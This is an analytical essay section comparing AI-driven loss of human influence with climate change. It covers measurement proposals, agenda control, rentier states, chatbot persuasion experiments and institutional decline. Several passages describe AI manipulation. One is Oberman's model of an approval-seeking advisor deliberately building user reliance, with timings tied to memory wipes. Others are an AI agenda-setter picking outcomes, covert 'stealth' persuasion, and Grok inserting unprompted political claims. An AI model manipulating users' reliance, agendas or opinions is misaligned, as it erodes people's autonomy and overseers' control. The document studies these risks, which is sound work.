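Job loss bears more directly on human influence, because people gain some of it by being needed at work. A government can pay workers who lose their jobs, which replaces only their income, or it can require that a person make certain decisions. The requirement also preserves some influence, at least while that person still has real discretion. Protests over job losses could lead to either response, but payments seem more likely. AI companies have far less reason to oppose wage insurance than a limit on what customers may do with their products, and workers with rent to pay may reasonably prefer the money.

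Action against visible harms could still protect human influence by accident. A town that blocks a data centre slows the growth of computing power whatever its reasons, although the company may build elsewhere. Campaigns over bills and jobs also leave behind organisations with members, money and political contacts, which could later take up the question of who makes decisions. This is probably the best reason to expect present harms to help protect that influence, but there is little evidence of it yet.

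The public may also get angry at AI for damage it didn't cause. The economist Ilian Mihov told Yicai that companies that blame layoffs on AI are making an excuse for having hired too many people during and after the pandemic. If Jedlička is right that public blame matters more than the true cause, those companies may be inviting limits on AI by using it to cover up their own bad planning.

One way to tell what people are protesting about is to see whether compensation ends the protest. A town that accepts a data centre in return for cheap electricity was worried about its bills. A union that turns down generous redundancy pay and insists that its members keep the final say over their work is defending their influence. The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 was closer to the union example than most opposition to data centres has been.

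## Whether lost influence can be measured without a thermometer

Nobody senses the planet warming from one year to the next, but thermometers show the trend. No comparable instrument exists for human influence. One would help people notice that they are losing influence even when the loss is pleasant. How much its absence matters for the comparison depends on what climate readings accomplish.

### Four jobs that climate readings do

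Temperature and carbon dioxide readings help people to detect a change, trace its cause, set a target and check whether countries comply with it.

Climate instruments are extremely good at detecting change. Those on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, have recorded the carbon dioxide in the air almost every day since 1958. Kalau (2026), in *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide*, describes a climb from about 315 parts per million to more than 420, in a record that survived several interruptions. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The Keeling Curve* lists recent values. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures the global average. Its October 2026 update, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026), puts the rise during 2025 at 2.06 parts per million, give or take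 0.08, which makes one year's change about 25 times its margin of error.

Scientists can also trace the cause. NOAA calculates how much heat each long-lived greenhouse gas traps, and attributes 81% of the increase in trapped heat since 1990 to carbon dioxide. Scientists can separate natural influences from human ones too. The Met Office's *Strong El Niño drives 2027 CO₂ rise towards record levels* (2026) forecasts an unusually large rise in carbon dioxide for 2027, because El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, weakens the natural sinks that absorb the gas. In the forecast, this effect adds to the rise that people cause.

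Governments can set a target because warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Each further tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it, and the two effects roughly cancel. The IPCC's most recent full assessment of the physical science, from 2021, estimates 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

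Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025. Stopping at 1.7 °C, the lower end of UNEP's best case, leaves 0.33 °C of further warming. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂, that allows about 730 billion tonnes. People would emit that much in 17 years at the 2026 rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year, leaving aside methane and other gases. The ends of the likely range for warming per tonne give 12 and 28 years. Even with a range that wide, a minister can estimate how much warming another year of delay would add.

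The readings help least with checking whether a country has met its emissions target, so even climate policy relies partly on accounting. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so an instrument in Hawaii can't show how much Germany emitted. Governments calculate their emissions mainly from records of the fuel their countries burn, and compare them with a baseline such as 1990, the year the Kyoto Protocol used. Atmospheric measurements provide only a rough check on the total.

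### What good readings did not achieve

According to the same NOAA update, carbon dioxide rose by an average of 1.6 parts per million a year in the 1980s, 1.5 in the 1990s and 2.5 in 2016–2025. The rise sped up while the evidence of climate change was getting stronger. If organised opposition or free riding explains the delay in acting, better temperature measurements would not have prevented it. The lack of a measure for lost influence is therefore an extra obstacle only to the extent that people would act on such a measure.

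Measurement also depends on institutions that governments can cut. In June 2026 the Trump administration was dismantling a $386 million network of ocean sensors, as Hammerschlag (2026) reported in *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation's coastlines*. In August the federal government stopped supporting NOAA's Arctic Report Card, which had tracked the region for 20 years, according to ABC News' *Federal government ends support for key Arctic climate report* (2026).

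The latest dispute concerns the weather satellites due to replace the current generation in the 2030s. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* that the administration cut the number of satellites from six to four and the instruments on them from five to two. That lowered the expected cost from $19.6 billion to $13 billion. CNN had reported that officials also wanted to limit the satellites' use for climate research. Gardner (2026) writes in *Cuts to Satellite Program Add "Uncertainty" and "Risk," Suggests GAO Report* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in October that the plan could "put vital observations at risk".

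These cuts do real damage, but they can't hide the planet's warming, because other countries run their own stations and satellites. A measure of human influence that relied on one government office or one company's data would have no such backup.

### Counting how much people use AI

Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for each of the systems they discuss. For the economy, they would look beyond labour's share of GDP to the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth shifts between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content is made mostly by AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. Their political metrics include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic methods still change outcomes.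 They also suggest measuring how complex laws become, as a proxy for whether a person can still understand them.

A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, sets out to gather metrics of this kind in one place.

Several of the metrics could detect a change, but tracing its cause would be harder. Labour's share of GDP can fall because unions weaken or a few firms come to dominate a market, and legislators wrote incomprehensible laws long before they had AI. The metrics also have no target. Nobody knows what share of songs AI could write before culture stopped serving people, or whether such a share exists.

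A more basic problem is that adoption figures count how much people use AI, but don't separate uses that give people influence from uses that take it away. Suppose all programmers have AI write all their code. They may be building things they could never have built before, or approving code they don't understand for an employer who will soon not need them. Adoption is 100% in both cases. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, describes both sides of this in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make, and feels that his agency has grown in many ways. He also writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

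Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system covers. These measures are closer to influence than adoption is, but they also need interpreting. An official who overturns 2 of every 100 recommendations may be catching every mistake if the AI makes only two, but if it makes ten, she is missing at least eight.

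An inspector could test whether an official is checking an AI's work by slipping known errors into the official's files and counting how many she catches. The test would be useful, but it would mostly cover the kinds of error that somebody had thought of. It would also reveal little about an official who notices real errors but lets them stand because she expects to be blamed if she overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong. Interviews might uncover that, but they would cost much more.

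### Comparing people with what they could do alone

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published in August 2026, Oberman proposes a measure that deals directly with the adoption problem, for an AI system that can only give advice. The index is what a person could have attained without the advisor minus what they can expect to attain with it, judged by what they wanted at the outset. Suppose two people use the AI equally often, and each could have reached 80 points alone. If one can expect to reach 60 with the advisor, that person's index is 20, a loss. If the other can expect to reach 90, the index is −10, a gain.

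The index adds two kinds of loss. The advisor may already have steered the person into a worse position, for instance by persuading them to sell a car they needed. It may also have made them so used to following advice that they can no longer be sure of getting what they want if the advice turns bad. The index then subtracts a credit for any help the advisor gives.

Oberman illustrates the growth of this habit with a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. In the model, ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. From one round to the next it changes as follows:

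ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades when nothing reinforces it. An advisor rewarded for users' approval may gain by building reliance, because people who already defer to it question its answers less and rate them higher.

In the paper's smallest example, a person left alone always chooses a hard task they value, while the advice points to an easy one they don't. The loss in each round, measured by what the person can still guarantee, then equals ε, the probability that they follow the advice. A message that builds reliance immediately lowers the advisor's approval by 0.1 points and raises ε by 1% of the remaining distance to 1. Every later round brings the advisor extra approval equal to ε. If reliance never fades and the advisor values each round at 95% of the one before, the formulas imply that it does best by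 building reliance for 64 rounds and then stopping, at which point the person follows its advice 47% of the time. If somebody wipes the advisor's memory every 15 rounds, building reliance never benefits the advisor, but it does if the wipes come every 16 rounds.

A regulator who measured reliance on AI advice only on the day the product launched would find none and approve it. To check compliance, regulators would have to keep measuring reliance after launch, just as countries recalculate their emissions every year.

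The index is only theoretical so far and would be difficult to apply to real people. It treats what people want as fixed, although advice can change that too. It also assumes that unassisted skill never fades. Suppose the person who could reach 80 alone now reaches 70 with AI, and after years without practice could reach only 50 alone. They have lost 10 points compared with their original ability but appear to gain 20 compared with their present ability, so the AI looks more helpful as their own skill declines. Oberman avoids that mistake by fixing the baseline at the start, but the model still leaves out the loss of skill.

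Researchers can run an experiment to estimate what a person would have done without AI. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial did something like this when it tested doctors before, during and after their use of AI. A whole society has no such control group, because a country that kept AI out would differ from its neighbours in many other ways and would still trade with them.

Oberman also says that the results cover one relationship at a time. Like the conversation grades that Sharma and colleagues used, those results can't show whether people are losing influence collectively.

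Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, come closer to a measure for a population. They define a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain, whatever they actually want. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of power, and losing half of those options removes one bit. Uncertain options count for less. Their preferred setting squares each probability, so a 50% chance counts a quarter as much as a certainty.

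Their total for a population gives the least weight to the most powerful people, and in the limit none. Gains by a few AI owners therefore could not offset everyone else's losses, although they could in a figure for average income. However, the calculation needs a model of how the world responds to whatever people might do. A programmer can write one for a small simulated world, but nobody has one for a country. Using the formula as a public statistic would also go beyond its intended purpose, which is to guide an AI system's choices.

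### Why training compute is a weak substitute

Computing power can be measured without these hypothetical comparisons. It is the closest thing in AI to a tonne of carbon dioxide, since an inspector can count chips and the hours they run. It is already part of the law. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that the European Union's AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that a US framework of the time set a threshold at 10²⁶.

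Training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when officials drafted the AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. More compute then fairly reliably meant a better model. Developers now also rely on methods such as training on AI-generated data and teaching models to reason after pretraining. Rules on compute often don't count these methods.

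Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about as much now as it did in 1990, but an operation yields more capability every year. A compute limit that seemed strict when a parliament passed it could therefore soon permit much more capable models.

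This also makes compute less useful for checking compliance with a treaty. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, so some of the strongest may have used more compute. That makes the problem less urgent but doesn't remove it. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so counting it remains worthwhile for anyone who wants to slow development.

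Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in which jobs they can do.

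Even a perfect measure of AI capability would not measure how much influence people have lost, because that depends on how AI is used. People lose no decisions to a model that nobody uses, however capable it is, and a mediocre model could run every benefits office in a country.

Some company data bear more directly on who makes decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The first two measures describe delegation inside one organisation, and a bank or a ministry could publish similar measures.

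But outsiders would need a way to check the figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard that can be even with a cooperative company. METR had extensive access and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This may be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. Oil companies have no comparable control over what scientists publish about the air on Mauna Loa.

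### Counting who can decide

Alvin Moon, a mathematician at RAND, worked with Boudreaux on a measure of collective influence. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published in April, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

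On a five-member board with majority rule, for example, any three members can settle a decision. There are ten ways to choose three out of five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | Human-only coalitions | Mixed coalitions | AI-only coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
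| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

After two of the five seats have passed to AI, the three remaining people can still decide alone. Once a third seat passes, only the AI systems can. Someone who checked only whether people held a majority would see no change until then. Counting the three-person groups that could decide without AI reveals the change much earlier, since the first AI seat removes six of the ten. With two AI seats, the three people have to be unanimous to decide without AI. If they split two to one and the AI systems vote together, the side that the AI systems join wins. The AI systems might well vote together if both run the same model.

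The minimal coalitions stay at three members throughout because the number of seats and the voting rule don't change. If the board cut seats instead of giving them to AI, the coalitions could shrink, since two people can decide on a three-person board. Moon and Boudreaux count removing people from decisions and adding AI systems to the deciding group as separate ways of losing agency, so it makes sense that they track coalition size as well as membership.

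The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A board of five people who must all agree would fit that description, as would one human dictator, so any warning must include who is in the coalition.

For organisations that decide by vote, this measure does more of the four jobs than any other. An auditor can detect a change from the membership list and see which seats caused it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum human participation in decisive coalitions for areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure, which would give inspectors a target to check. The details of such a rule would matter a lot. On a board with three AI members, requiring at least one human vote in favour would let the human members block a decision if none of them voted for it, but they still couldn't adopt one by themselves.

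The method is harder to apply to a labour market or a culture, where nobody votes and there is no membership list. One could treat a company's purchasing decisions as a series of small votes, but somebody would have to judge which of them matter.

### How control of the agenda escapes the count

People can hold every seat and still have little influence if AI chooses what they vote on. Suppose the board wants a new supplier and an AI system reduces forty bids to three. All ten minimal coalitions are still human, yet the board can't choose any of the other thirty-seven bids. Boudreaux calls this kind of control "practically invisible" in the RAND interview, because people don't know about the options the AI left out.

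Even the order of the votes can decide the result. Suppose a board of five is choosing between A, B and C. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the board votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, and everyone votes for the option they prefer each time, the option that enters last always wins. An AI secretary that sets the order can therefore pick the result without having a vote.

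That trick depends on members who don't look ahead. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues study an agenda setter who has no vote but can adjust proposals as the voting goes on. They find that the setter can gain "dictatorial power" if the voters' preferences leave enough room for manipulation. Their model assumes that everybody's preferences are common knowledge. This is rarely true of a real board, though an AI system that had read all the members' emails might come close to knowing their preferences.

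Moon and Boudreaux include agenda control among the ways people can lose agency, but it is hard to observe. The board could sometimes ask a few people to draw up a shortlist without AI, then compare it with the AI's. In June 2026, RAND was developing what Boudreaux calls "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. Agenda control also predates AI, since civil servants have long drawn up shortlists for ministers, so auditors would need to know how much choice ministers had before AI.

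### Whether a set of indicators would be enough

Governments already manage things that no single instrument can measure, such as inflation. Statisticians price a basket of goods, weight each item by how much households spend on it, and publish the change. People argue about what belongs in the basket, but central banks still aim for a number, often 2%, and the public can see when they miss it.

Inflation indices measure every item in money and weight it by how much people spend on it. Human influence has no common unit for comparing AI-written songs with AI seats on a tribunal. Democracy is a closer comparison. Indices such as V-Dem combine judgements about elections, courts and freedoms, and researchers use them to detect decline and compare countries. These indices are useful, although a government can dispute its score more easily than its temperature record.

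The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would measure power over AI by combining the resources that groups such as AI companies, governments and the public have, the means by which they influence one another, how much of one another's behaviour they can affect, and how likely they are to succeed. Its designers have worked out the concept and recommend that a varied panel of experts settle the contents through repeated rounds of anonymous questions, which could take a while because experts disagree so much about AI. The index would compare groups of people and organisations but leave out the power of the algorithms themselves, so it might show power moving from the public to AI companies but would probably miss managers losing control of their company to the AI that runs it.

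Combining measures of human influence into one score could also hide important differences in where influence has been lost. If the economy, culture and the state each start at 100, an average of 80 could mean that all three have fallen to 80, or that the economy has fallen to 40 while the other two have not changed. The first might be a slow general drift, and the second an emergency. Separate indicators would be safer than a single index.

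A set of such indicators could probably detect a serious loss. If override rates, time spent on decisions and human-only coalitions all fell together, chance or an odd definition would be an unlikely explanation. The indicators could also help trace the cause if they fell first in the offices that adopted AI first. Setting a target is the hardest part, because nothing like the 0.45 °C figure links any of these indicators to harm. But central banks' 2% inflation target isn't based on a law of nature either, and a parliament wouldn't need to know where the point of no return lies to require that a person be able to overturn any refusal of benefits.

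The lack of a thermometer for lost influence makes the comparison with climate change moderately too optimistic. Governments can honestly doubt that the loss is happening, and agreements between states are harder to verify. Both problems are smaller for a rule about a particular court or ministry, where counting is possible.

Establishing a baseline may be the more urgent problem. Climate scientists began measuring at Mauna Loa in 1958, long after people had started burning coal, but they learned from air trapped in old ice that carbon dioxide had stayed at 270–280 parts per million from the end of the last ice age until about 1850. Minutes and court files preserve some of how people made decisions before AI, but they rarely show how long an official thought about a case or which options a minister's staff considered and dropped. Researchers who want that information have to collect it while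 some offices still work without AI.

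## Whether AI weakens the institutions that would have to respond

The third difference from climate change is that governments might have to restrain a technology that by then does much of their work and talks to their voters every day. A warmer climate makes governing harder because floods and wildfires take up money and officials' time. AI, unlike warming, can process benefit claims and give voters arguments against a policy such as a carbon tax.

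The four climate explanations cover why a government delays acting, but they apply much less to a government that has lost the means to act by the time it wants to. If AI causes that loss, these explanations understate the gap.

### Revenue that doesn't depend on citizens

Most governments depend on taxes on what their citizens earn and spend, so they have a reason to keep people educated, productive and willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public schooling and political rights to this dependence and to the need for soldiers and officials. Governments would have less reason to maintain these conditions if AI produced most of the income they tax.

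Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, 80 of it from people's wages and spending. If people withhold a quarter of their 80, by striking, emigrating or hiding their income, the government loses a fifth of its budget. Now suppose that AI businesses pay 190 and people pay only 10. If people again withhold a quarter of their share, the government loses 2.5 out of 200, or about 1%, and can afford to ignore them.

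The nearest real cases are oil-funded "rentier states", whose governments need little tax from their citizens and can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less accountable. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways unrelated to oil. They instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil made a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data in 2014 and found that oil did hold back transitions to democracy, but only after many governments had taken over the industry from foreign companies in the 1970s.

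If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who gets the profits. Private companies own most of AI, as foreign companies once owned most of the oil, so governments would depend on AI profits only if they taxed the companies heavily or took a share in them. The public fund of AI profits that the Resources essay proposes would move the AI economy towards the arrangement under which oil seems to have done the most political harm.

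Norway is more encouraging, since it was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one. But most Norwegians have jobs and pay tax, so Norway can't show what happens to a democracy that no longer needs its people's work. Pensioners may be a better test. They do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners rely on rules that working people support because they expect to grow old too. The evidence from oil makes the tax mechanism plausible for countries where democracy is weak or absent, but it settles very little about established democracies.

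### Soldiers, police and the law

A government also needs people to enforce its orders, and this limits what it can do. If it badly mistreats the people it recruits from, its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

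A government with automated weapons and surveillance would need far fewer people to agree with it. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a government might predict unrest and suppress it before protesters could put real pressure on the state. Engineers could build military AI to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever updates the software could remove that safeguard.

In a working democracy, people rarely have to rely on soldiers disobeying orders, so this mechanism would do little to delay an AI law next year. It matters more for whether people could recover their influence after losing it.

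Changes to the law would matter sooner. Politicians may come to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. As AI drafts and interprets more of the law, people may find it too complex to use without AI. Citizens can question a human official, but checking an AI system's decision may take another AI system. An oversight board could then keep its formal powers but have little real control. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state might look excellent from the outside, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

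Most people already find the law so complex that they hire lawyers, so complexity alone doesn't put it beyond human control. From 2015, under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used software to demand money back from welfare recipients. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights, and the government dropped most of the checks that staff used to make. The method was unlawful, but the government didn't concede this in court until 2019. The claimants probably had an easier time challenging it because anyone can understand averaging. A judge would find it harder to assess a decision made by a model if nobody could explain how the model reached it.

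### Remedies that shift the burden

People who are losing influence in one area can try to use the influence they still have in another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may only move the problem from one area to the other. If people lose their wages to AI, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People then depend more on the state while the state depends less on them, which gives it economic leverage over them. If AI fills culture with harmful material, the state can regulate it, but officials then gain power over how citizens understand the world. Giving voters more control over the state would guard against both dangers, but it would also leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

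Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend had to compete for money in the annual budget like other spending. People living on an AI dividend would likewise depend on whoever set the size of the payment. But Alaskans could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who promised larger payments.

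Shifting the burden to another institution does harm only if that institution is also weakening. For example, a basic income protects people if the state paying it still answers to voters. The warning is most useful as a reason to ask, of any remedy, what people could do if the state broke its promise.

### Capture by industry

Climate policy has also suffered, in part, from weakened institutions. A sceptic can fairly argue that the fossil fuel industry captured many of the institutions that were supposed to regulate it. The sociologist Robert Brulle, in *The Climate Lobby* (2018), counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying the US Congress over climate legislation between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel, transport and utility companies and their allies outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms by about ten to one.

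AI companies and investors have moved quickly into electoral politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025, ahead of the 2026 US elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. That is about as much in five months as all sides together used to spend in a year on lobbying over climate legislation, which averaged about $120 million by Brulle's total. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for campaigning and the other for lobbying, and prices have risen since 2016.

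The AI industry is also more divided than the oil industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Oil companies have rarely funded the campaigns of politicians who wanted to restrict them.

The climate explanations based on distributive conflict already predict that an industry with money at stake will fight strict rules, but they don't account for an AI company's direct access to voters. An oil company that wants to change voters' minds has to buy advertisements, whereas an AI company already talks to those voters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. That was clumsy enough for users to notice,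 but a company could try something subtler.

Governments could also come to rely on AI more than they relied on oil, because they can use AI to draft regulations, including the rules on AI itself.

### How far chatbots can change voters' minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with almost 77,000 British adults and 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model for about nine minutes. Compared with people who had not had a persuasive conversation, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

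The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. About 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. A small open model that the researchers trained for persuasion did at least as well as a version of GPT-4o, so rules that bind only the largest companies would not stop others from using the technique.

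Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment during real election campaigns. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the model's candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100. They estimate that political advertising, by comparison, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Scientific American reports stronger results among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the effect did not depend on deception.

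People presumably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. Few voters have a settled view on how much work a ministry should hand to AI, so they may be easier to persuade on that question, in either direction.

AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. It also moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The advantage seems to come from volume, since AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, debaters who had received extra coaching did just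 as well. Participants were also very poor at telling when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues see two ways AI could concentrate power. The best AI might go to whoever can pay for it. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. A company that opposed a limit on AI could have its model decline to argue for one.

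Opinions matter more when people act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two studies, a short conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Campaigns for and against limits on AI could use such conversations equally easily.

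Most of these effects fade, as the follow-up surveys show.

| Experiment | Time to follow-up | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, policy issues | One month | 36–42% of the first effect |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025, candidates | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI against human experts | 5–10 months | 1.9 points out of 12.9 |
| The same team's test with charity donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect on a new donation |

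A chatbot that people use every day could keep renewing the effect. Velez and colleagues tested this by building an AI assistant and recruiting 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, the assistant began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The topic is relevant because some AI developers are interested in basic income as an answer to job losses.

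Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. At the end, the researchers gave another group a single open conversation about basic income, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects correspond to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the stealth group had come across the argument. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the assistant, and the share rose to 60%. Dividing the effect by that share gives roughly 0.06 standard deviations for each person who came across the argument in passing, still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

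Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. Their study is the best evidence so far against the fear of silent mass persuasion, although it covers only one topic over eight weeks. It also leaves out people who raise politics with a chatbot themselves. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used AI to look for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election.

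All these experiments measured what individuals thought or did, mostly within minutes of a conversation. A parliament can still pass laws after voters change their minds. To weaken a country's ability to respond, persuasion would have to keep people from seeing one side of an argument for years, or turn them against elections and courts themselves, and none of the experiments tested either.

### AI that helps people agree

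The same skill with words can help people settle their differences. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described a system that reads the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement meant to win wide support, and revises it after members criticise it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the AI outperforms professional mediators.

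Later tests took place outside the laboratory. In early 2025 the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what it should become over the next 25 years and used AI to help sort the answers. Nearly 8,000 people took part, and they agreed widely on many proposals. But participants chose whether to take part, and the city did not have to act on the results. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a discussion, and expected it to be worse, if AI would help run it.

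AI can also inform people. In trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that using a chatbot raised political knowledge about as much as searching the web did. A government that used AI in these ways might understand its citizens better. It would also give the AI some control of the agenda, because whoever drafts the compromise chooses which disagreements to leave out.

### Whether AI erodes institutions from inside

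In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", including the rule of law, universities and the free press. They think the damage comes from using AI as its makers intend.

One argument is that institutions last because the people in them pass on expertise, argue over decisions and feel responsible to one another. For example, a junior official who has written fifty refusal letters might notice that a rule treats carers unfairly and tell her manager, who takes it up with the ministry. If AI writes the letters, she never learns the work, and nobody pauses over an unfair case or raises it with the manager. The office sends its letters faster but loses one of its ways of correcting itself.

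Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies, "relative to what?" In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, when real ones often work badly. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. In the refusal-letter example, Perlman could ask how often a junior official's complaint reaches the ministry.

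Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, thinks Perlman's question somewhat misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care more about the norms and relationships that hold an institution together than about its output. But he doubts that AI started the decline of institutions, and calls AI "an accelerant" instead. Public trust in institutions had been falling for years, and people inside them had already become less willing to accept their rules and hierarchies.

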